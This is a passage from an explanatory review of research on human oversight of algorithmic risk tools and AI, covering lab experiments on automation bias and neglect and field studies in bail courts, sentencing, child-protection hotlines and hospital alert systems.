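Attention also fades when errors are rare. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes. If a tool is wrong in one case out of ten, a careful reviewer finds an error every hour and 40 minutes on average. If it is wrong in one case out of a thousand, finding an error takes about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at the Wharton School, argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that workers rationally put in less effort as the AI improves, and that it becomes expensive to pay them enough to keep looking. Yet a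 better tool needs a more discerning reviewer. Paying for attention might not be enough either. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

Finally, reviewers may follow advice they believe is wrong because disagreeing is risky for them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who treats the recommendation as a default and faces an extra penalty, such as an audit or public blame, for a mistake made against it. Suppose a judge considers wrongly releasing a defendant four times as bad as wrongly jailing one. The judge should then jail anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a bad release against the tool's advice also brings the judge a personal penalty five times as bad as a wrongful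 jailing, the threshold after a recommendation to jail falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. The judge now jails a defendant whose risk they put at 15% after considering the recommendation and everything said in court.

In this model, the designer can reduce the harm by making the tool recommend jail less often, or by withholding its advice when its prediction is uncertain. The model is theoretical, but it suggests a limit to training as a remedy for automation bias, since teaching judges statistics would not help those who already know the tool is wrong and jail the defendant anyway.

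### When reviewers know no more than the tool

Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each read short profiles of 25 real American defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date before trial. A randomly assigned group also saw predictions from a tool the researchers had built to resemble those used in American courts. The score for each prediction was 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. The false positive rate is the share of defendants with no rearrest or missed court date whom a 50% threshold would have flagged.

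| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the tool's prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People predicted more accurately with the tool than without it, but less accurately than the tool alone. Those who saw its prediction changed it 59% of the time. Over their 25 cases, 24% of them beat the tool and 64% did worse than it. More confident participants tended to do worse, so an organisation couldn't have identified the good reviewers by asking how confident they were.

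Participants also raised the tool's estimate more often for Black defendants (30%) than for White defendants (22%). Facts such as prior arrests and convictions, which are more common in the records of Black defendants, statistically explained this gap. Participants were counting these facts a second time, because the tool's estimate already included them.

In a larger experiment, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tried several ways of presenting the prediction to 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loans from LendingClub. The average scores included:

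| | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who made their own estimate first, then saw the prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Asking people to commit to an estimate before seeing the tool's prediction worked best. Part of the benefit appeared in that first estimate, apparently because people had learned from the tool's predictions on earlier cases what a reasonable estimate looked like. Explaining the prediction, or filling it in as the default answer, made no significant difference compared with simply showing it. Instant feedback on outcomes lowered scores.

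People could not tell how accurate the tool was in any of these versions. In three of the five bail versions that included the tool, they relied on it less in the cases where it performed better. That is close to the worst thing a reviewer can do, because it raises *f* and lowers *c*.

These participants had little chance of beating the tool. Apart from the defendants' race and gender, they saw only the facts the tool had used, and an expert with the same data as a well-fitted formula can only do worse on average. The best strategy was to accept every prediction. In the first experiment, the few people who said they had done this earned the highest average score.

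The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test with professionals, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between the two people in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how a chosen person had performed. One group had no AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

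Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI than they did with their own choices. But they picked the applicant the AI rated higher only about 55% of the time, even when the gap in ratings was large. Participants with an AI earned no more than those without one. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

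If reviewers override about 45% of outputs, whether right or wrong, *c*/*f* is 1, and they lower the accuracy of any tool that is right more than half the time. A tool with 90% accuracy would drop to 54%.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. This fits how often they overrode the AI, but the AI still influenced whom they favoured. They favoured women when working without AI, but not with the fair AI, and they favoured men with the generic AI. Reviewers can evidently reject most of a tool's useful advice and still absorb its bias. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

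### When reviewers know something extra

The case for human review is much stronger when the reviewer has information the tool lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had learned only from X-rays, so the history was new information. Many of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

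The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of its predictions and theirs would have raised the AUC to 0.88.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

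The AI's benefits and harms cancelled out on average. It helped when it rated a condition as very unlikely, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, but worsened the judgments of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

ln(final odds) = 0.88 × ln(own odds) + 0.26 × ln(strength of the AI's evidence)

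The strength of the evidence is the probability of the AI's output for a patient with the condition, divided by its probability for a patient without it. If the AI's evidence were entirely new, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's output is nine times as likely for a patient with the condition as for one without it. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at only 34%. The researchers call this underweighting of the AI's evidence "automation neglect".

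Automation neglect by itself wastes good information, but it shouldn't make a radiologist do worse than one without AI, because the radiologist still moves part of the way toward the right answer. The harm came from a second mistake: radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. If the radiologist's 20% and the AI's output are both based on the same faint shadow, the AI has added almost no information, so the right answer is still about 20% and moving to 34% is an error. Green and Chen's participants double-counted in the same way when they reacted to prior convictions that the tool had already included.

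The model describes the typical radiologist, but individuals varied a lot. On average, 48% of them improved with AI. Another experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight, which also lends some support to automation neglect.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. Few should go to a radiologist who can see it, which is what people usually have in mind when they call for a human in the loop. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment, many more cases should go to them with the AI's help.

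Moehring has suggested another solution, which is to pair the radiologist with a slightly weaker AI trained on information the radiologist doesn't have. This could make a better team. It is plausible under the override condition, since a reviewer is more likely to spot a tool's mistakes if they don't tend to make the same ones.

### Whether the person or the tool is better alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The tasks varied widely, and the result depended heavily on which of the two was better. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the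 AI was better, and 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better.

Their best illustration is a single set of experiments that used the same design, and an AI with the same accuracy, on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so reviewers had to beat about the same ratio, 2.7, and the difference in results must come from the people. In 100 bird pictures, the AI got 27 wrong, and people must have corrected at least 17 of them to reach 90% accuracy. In 100 hotel reviews, they changed at least four right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This seems right, because someone who can't tell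 a fake review from a real one can't tell when the AI has misclassified it.

Across the experiments, two common remedies, explaining the AI's output and showing its confidence level, had no significant effect on how people and AI together compared with the better of the two alone. Combinations did worse on decisions, the kind of task that risk tools support, than on creative tasks such as writing. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, and their results were promising but far too imprecise to rely on.

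The comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, because chance partly determines whether the human or the AI scores better alone in each experiment, and the better score therefore tends to be slightly inflated. The average of −0.23 is also a poor forecast for any particular bank or hospital, because I² (the share of variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance) was 98%.

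All of these experiments date from before mid-2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

Even a much smaller gap in accuracy leaves little room for review to reduce errors. Suppose an AI diagnoses 80% of cases correctly and a physician working alone diagnoses 50%. Suppose also that the physician reviews the AI's answers and corrects half of its mistakes, which is generous because the AI probably errs on harder cases than average. Review then reduces errors only if the physician wrongly changes fewer than one in eight of the AI's correct answers. Working alone, the physician would have reached a different diagnosis in about half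 of those cases, so they would have to defer to the AI almost every time it was right and still recognise when it was wrong.

Stronger AI therefore moves more tasks into the group where combinations did worse than the AI alone. But when the AI was better than people, people with AI still did 0.74 standard deviations better than people without it. A hospital that now relies on unaided doctors would probably gain from giving them an AI tool that is more accurate than they are, but could lose some of that gain by letting them overrule it freely.

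### Are these experiments too artificial?

Critics often object that participants in laboratory experiments lack the information and stakes that people have at work. A loan officer can phone the applicant's employer, and a judge can watch the defendant answer questions. Both also stand to lose more than a small bonus if they get a case badly wrong.

The objection about information is largely right for the bail, loan and hiring experiments, because reviewers had almost no information that the tool lacked. These experiments are a good test of whether people can recognise a tool's mistakes from the same facts, but they tell us little about whether a loan officer who knows about an applicant's new job should override a score.

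Microsoft's medical test had the same weakness. Its 21 physicians got about 20% of the cases right, but they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. They would probably have done better with their usual resources, so the test likely exaggerates the AI's lead over physicians in ordinary practice.

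The radiologist experiment is harder to dismiss because its participants were professionals using an interface like their usual one. They were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. The AI's predictions didn't improve their average accuracy when they had the clinical history.

Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, tried to imitate a judge's stakes with money. Participants became more responsive to a machine's advice about defendants when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid to be right or to avoid a particular kind of mistake. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's worry that pressure to comply can change decisions without making them better informed.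 Small payments are a weak substitute, though, for a judge's fear of releasing someone who then commits a murder.

Experts doing their real jobs are sometimes little influenced by a model's score. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment in the admissions office of a selective American university, which received 19,545 applications. Two models with similar overall accuracy scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and disagreed on 73% of them. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, along with the whole application. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, those whose higher score was shown were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

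This suggests that experts with a full file can resist a partly arbitrary score, unlike the professionals who adopted the generic AI's bias. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the margin of error allows for an effect of up to about 1 percentage point, a quarter of their chance of admission. Admission decisions also have no correct answer to check against, so the experiment can't show whether ignoring the score improved them.

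Laboratory sessions are also short, so they can miss changes in how reviewers behave over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists at a hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and each was reading almost twice as many scans a month. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have had less time to disagree with it.

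## Field evidence from courts and child protection

The most direct test of human review is to study professionals using a risk tool on real cases. Researchers have done this in bail courts and child-protection agencies, with results that seem to conflict. In a Wisconsin county, a tool's advice did not measurably change a judge's accuracy. In a large American city, nine in ten judges did worse than the tool they were overriding. In a child-protection trial, social workers did better with a tool than without one, and probably better than the tool alone.

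### A bail trial with one judge

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a risk tool in a criminal court. The trial assigned cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a hearing after each arrest, the judge chose between a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) and cash bail (money the defendant has to deposit to get out of jail).

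A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout from the Public Safety Assessment only in even-numbered cases. The printout had two scores from 1 to 6, for the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime, a recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. In every case the judge also had information that the tool did not use, from a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes from the lawyers, who added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

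The results so far cover 1,891 people arrested in the first year, whom the researchers followed for 12 months. Counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how often the judge demanded cash bail:

| Tool's recommendation | Judge didn't see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

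Seeing the recommendation moved the judge's decisions towards it in both directions, and the changes almost cancelled out. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 76% of cases when the judge had seen it and in 70% when the judge had not. An agency that attributed every match to the recommendation would therefore greatly overestimate the tool's influence.

Counting the judge's errors is harder. A miss is visible because the defendant gets a signature bond and then, for example, commits a crime. A false alarm is cash bail for somebody who would have behaved on a signature bond, and nobody can observe how that person would have behaved (the selective labels problem). Because cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. If the judge correctly releases an extra 1% of defendants in one group, false alarms in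 that group must be lower by the same 1%. The researchers can therefore measure the difference between the groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes, 22.4% of cases were misses and 52.4% were correct releases without the printout, compared with 21.3% and 53.1% with it. Misses and false alarms both fell by about one point. The total error rate fell by a little under two points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way on these raw counts. After adjusting for differences between defendants, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The trial is good evidence against a large improvement in this courtroom but can't rule out a small one.

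Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, a study of child protection, also point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. Another judge might have used the same printout much better or much worse.

### Replacing the judge with the tool

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed the tool. The judge had no printout in 943 cases. The judge and the tool agreed in 659 of them, so those cases can't favour either. In another 195, the tool recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so the researchers know how those people behaved. In the remaining 89, the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge required cash bail, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers calculated the best and worst possible results for the tool in such cases.

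Even in its best case, the tool raised more false alarms than the judge, and the number of misses was not significantly different. For violent crime, the tool's total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's.

The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%. Because only about 6% of defendants were arrested for a violent crime, whichever one requires cash bail more often will almost always make more errors on a simple count. The tool's higher error count is therefore weaker evidence against it than it seems.

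The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for a wide range of relative weights on misses and false alarms. For violent crime, the judge was demonstrably better as long as a miss was less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would say a violent crime is much worse than an unnecessary demand for cash, and at those weights the comparison is inconclusive. For missed court dates, the judge was demonstrably better only if a false alarm was at least 1.6 times as bad as a miss. The tool was not demonstrably better at any ratio between 1:100 and 100:1.

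They ran the same test on Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts the checklist uses, and asked for a decision on each defendant. It too raised more false alarms than the judge. But Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, and it wasn't given the police officer's account. The instructions also didn't specify how much risk was too much. Its extra false alarms might therefore reflect a low threshold rather than poor predictions, and a court could correct that by asking for a probability and setting the threshold itself.

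### Sixty-two judges in one city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool, a simple points system, recommended detaining the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

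A judge might override the tool only because they want to release more people, which is a difference in values. To separate such differences from errors, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16% of those released miss court or get arrested. If releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have led to a misconduct rate of 14%, the judge's choices raised the rate by two percentage points.

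The tool would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they relied on cases being assigned to judges almost at random. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would miss court or be arrested if judges released everybody. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores to estimate the misconduct rate under the tool at each release rate.

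Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been if the tool alone had released the same share of defendants. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although that figure has a wide margin of error. The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 15.9%, slightly above the estimate for all defendants, so the defendants they jailed were apparently no riskier than those they released.

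The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar experience and political affiliations. Judges with a past career in law enforcement were less likely to be in this better group, and no other characteristic significantly predicted performance.

These results depend on the line the researchers drew. If they had assumed nothing about how jailed defendants would have behaved, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. But some judges released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups, so the line didn't have to extend far beyond the data. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possibility beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The finding that most judges added errors therefore seems fairly secure. However, the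 method can't identify which individual overrides were mistakes. It also can't show whether judges would have done better or worse without the tool's advice, because all of them saw it.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree more than their main results suggest, because they set the tool's threshold differently. In the Wisconsin study, the tool kept its own threshold and recommended cash bail much more often than the judge required it. In the city study, the researchers adjusted the threshold to match each judge. A tool that ranks people well but has a harsh threshold could do worse than judges under the first method and better under the second.

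Suppose 25 out of 100 defendants would commit a crime if released:

| | Jailed | Would have offended | False alarms | Misses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Tool, own threshold | 36 | 14 | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| Tool, judge's release rate | 25 | 11 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

The tool makes three more errors than the judge when it uses its own threshold, but two fewer when it is set to match the judge's release rate. Someone who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm would prefer the tool in either case.

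The judges also had different information. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's account and sometimes heard from lawyers on both sides. In the city, judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a report that contained the tool's output, the charges and some personal details. The hearing was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, almost never with the prosecutor present. A judge with richer evidence has a better chance of recognising when a score is wrong. The Dane County judge might also have been unusually good, since even in the city about one judge in ten beat the tool.

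The choice of outcome probably matters less. Angelova and colleagues counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct, but got similar results for each separately and for violent crime. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. Different ways of handling selective labels might explain some of the disagreement, because the Wisconsin researchers relied on random assignment and best and worst cases, while those studying the city had to extrapolate. But the 87% figure suggests that the extrapolation does not produce the result by itself.

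The threshold and the judges' information are enough to explain the conflict between the two studies, so neither refutes the other, although nobody has tested this explanation by running both methods on the same court. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulated gains in bail also came from comparing judges with an algorithm that could match the judges' release rate or crime rate, so their result belongs with the city study's in this respect.

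### The effect of a recommendation by itself

A tool can change decisions without giving decision-makers new information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a policy change in Kentucky that nearly isolates this effect. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the state also recommended against money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk, but it did not change how it calculated risk.

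If judges cared only about the information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions. To test this, Albright compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it, before and after the change. Decisions not to set money bail became about 40% more common for defendants just below the line.

Part of that increase occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in these borderline cases. Judges also became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge could recognize as low risk without the software.

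Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge, because if a defendant commits a crime after a release that the state recommended, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Similarly, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely, just before the election, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to normal afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed throughout.

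These studies show why compliance with a recommendation is not the same as success. A lenient recommendation may be a good idea because jail harms people, but the increase in leniency isn't evidence that judges became better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Because judges respond to recommendations, whoever sets the threshold for one also has real power over decisions that formally belong to the judge.

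### Sentencing and the wider court evidence

Sentencing is harder to study than bail, because a judge may legitimately consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. A judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence for a terrible crime has not necessarily made a mistake.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges often overrode the tool, and its influence shrank over time. A defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted departures from its advice, usually towards leniency. Race also predicted departures, but Black defendants received longer sentences relative to the advice.

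Stevenson and Doleac also simulated judges always following the tool. In the simulation, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending was slightly higher. The simulation assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, so selective labels may make following the tool look safer than it would have been.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the meta-analysis rated the evidence as weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no sign that judges treat tools as a shortcut, because judges often override them. That is a reasonable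 description of average behaviour, but the Kentucky study shows that advice can shift decisions even when it adds no information.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers had an unusual chance to see whether reviewers notice when a tool is wrong. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child-abuse hotline have used a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. For each child in the family, it combines predictions of whether the child will be placed outside the home and whether someone will call the hotline about the child again. The worker sees the highest score and decides whether to send an investigator. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

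For a time, a technical fault made the live database sometimes return a zero in place of the correct value, so a parent's history could disappear from the tool's calculation. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers saw. Most were the same or close, but some were far enough off to move a case across the threshold for a supervisor's approval.

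Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong than when it was right, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use. They could also look up the county's records themselves, so they might still see a history that the tool had read as zero. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020), workers used their experience and outside information to send investigators to some families with low displayed scores.

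However, workers could appear to be catching errors when they were ignoring the tool. A worker who never looks at the score but has some skill at judging risk will still agree with correct scores more often than wrong ones, just as the Wisconsin judge usually agreed with recommendations that the judge hadn't seen. Two findings suggest that this is not the full explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers' decisions changed markedly after the tool arrived. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in another paper on the same fault, report that decisions came to match the tool's assessments more closely. Workers evidently did pay attention to the score, but gave it less weight when it didn't fit what they knew.

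The comparison is also limited because it measures correctness against the score the tool would have shown with the right data, not against what happened to the child. The workers' overrides may have corrected a data fault without correcting the model's own errors. A faulty zero is also relatively easy to catch because the true value exists elsewhere, but nobody can look up whether a model gives too much weight to a parent's old arrest.

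De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of similar accidental errors in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. Reviewers may therefore be better at catching errors in one direction than the other.

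*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that when workers at the Allegheny hotline used their discretion, the gap between the investigation rates of Black and White children was smaller than the tool alone would have produced. This is compatible with De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that introducing the tool neither significantly reduced nor worsened disparities, because that study compared workers' decisions before and after they had the tool, while Cheng and Stapleton's compared workers' decisions with the tool's own. The smaller gap doesn't show that workers made fewer errors. They could have narrowed it by sparing Black families unnecessary investigations or by overlooking children in danger, and investigation rates alone don't show which happened.

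### A trial that reduced injuries

The strongest evidence in favour of people working with a tool comes from Grimon and Mills, who ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases at an American child-protection agency. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports of abuse or neglect and chose which families to investigate. They had only minutes to discuss each family and investigated about 30% of families. For a random set of families, the team could open a tool that scored the child's risk of removal from home within two years. Teams didn't have to use the tool, but they did in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

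The researchers measured harm with hospital records from across the state. This avoids much of the selective labels problem, because a child's broken arm can appear in those records whether or not anyone has investigated the family. When teams had access to the tool, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average effect, but the benefit was concentrated among the 1% of children who suffered most. That group includes more than half of the children with hospital-confirmed maltreatment.

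The agency achieved this without investigating more families. Teams investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those who were in better health. They did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The tool could still have been responsible, because the score predicts removal from home, while the team has to decide whether an investigation would help. A family with a long history might get a high score every time, although the agency would learn little from a fifth investigation. A family with a lower score might need a visit the same day because a violent partner has just moved in.

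The teams' written notes suggest how the tool helped. With access to it, workers wrote more about things that complemented the score, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report. The gains were largest in complicated cases, including those where workers said they were unsure. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider the new allegation.

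The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. The researchers instead estimated how well the tool could have done alone, and concluded that teams using it probably did better. They also estimated that forcing teams to investigate families above a certain score probably wouldn't have helped. These estimates are weaker evidence than the randomized comparison between teams with and without the tool.

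The effects on disparities are less certain. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but the changes were not statistically significant. Workers with the tool investigated fewer Black children with low scores, and the researchers found no clear increase in harm to those children. But only 4% of the children were Black, so a modest increase could have gone undetected.

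These results come from one trial in one agency, so they also need to be replicated. Grimon and Mills describe a similar trial elsewhere that found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted that trial, and it was too small to show whether children were better off.

### When overrides add information

Reviewers in all these places had information that the tool lacked, so having it is not enough. Angelova and colleagues investigated why it helped some judges and harmed others. They trained a model to predict each group of judges' decisions from the facts in the tool, then estimated how the judges would have done if they had always followed their own usual pattern. The better and worse judges had almost identical patterns and would have got almost identical results, so the difference came from how they used information outside the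 tool.

The better judges did better than their own predicted decisions, so they must have noticed something useful in individual cases. The worse judges did worse than their predicted decisions, and their choices raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points compared with the tool. Their predictable use of the recorded facts accounted for only 0.7 of those points, so most of the increase came from inconsistency or from giving weak evidence too much weight.

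The worse judges were much less likely than the better judges to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people about whom court staff had recorded a specific warning, even though both facts predicted misconduct.

Vivid events also distorted decisions. When a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for murder or another serious violent crime, the judge who handled the new case then released fewer people in unrelated cases. The release rate was 5.4 percentage points lower on average over the next four shifts, then recovered, and the worse judges reacted more strongly. The judge was usually not the one who had released that defendant, so the event gave the judge almost no information about other defendants.

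The child-protection teams worked under conditions that probably made such mistakes less likely. Several people discussed each case, so one person's poor judgment had less influence. They had to write down the main points about the family, and each new report gave them evidence that the tool had not counted. Grimon and Mills found that fairness improved more in larger teams. But they didn't randomly vary team size or how teams discussed cases, so these conditions are only a plausible explanation for the teams' better results.

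A court that let only its apparently best judges override the tool would sometimes exclude the wrong people. Performance does persist to some extent, since a judge whose earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point worse than the tool's was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in later cases. But even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues considered most of the individual estimates too imprecise to say reliably how well a particular judge performed, and most agencies have far fewer cases per reviewer.

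## Field evidence from hospitals, lenders and benefit agencies

Hospitals have run larger studies of risk tools than courts have, and they can count deaths whether or not anyone acted on a warning. But most of these studies compare a hospital that has the tool, reviewers and new procedures with one that has none of them, so it is hard to tell how much the reviewers contributed. Lenders have come closer to testing the effect of reviewers. Benefit agencies offer no experimental evidence, but Michigan's agency rechecked tens of thousands of its own fraud findings after a scandal.

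### Nurses who screen alerts from a distance

Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company, uses a tool that estimates every hour how likely each ward patient is to die there or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. It issues an alert when the risk reaches 8%. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that this threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of deteriorations. Because the threshold is so low, most alerts presumably concern patients who would not have deteriorated in the next 12 hours.

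Specially trained nurses in another location read the patient's chart after each alert and decide whether someone needs to act. If so, they contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and calls the physician. Ward staff don't see the scores. Kaiser chose this arrangement to spare them constant alerts.

Kaiser Permanente introduced its alert system at 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and February 2019. The company's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) compares 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient set off an alert with 28,462 in which a patient would have set one off if the hospital had already had the system. With the system, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% without it.

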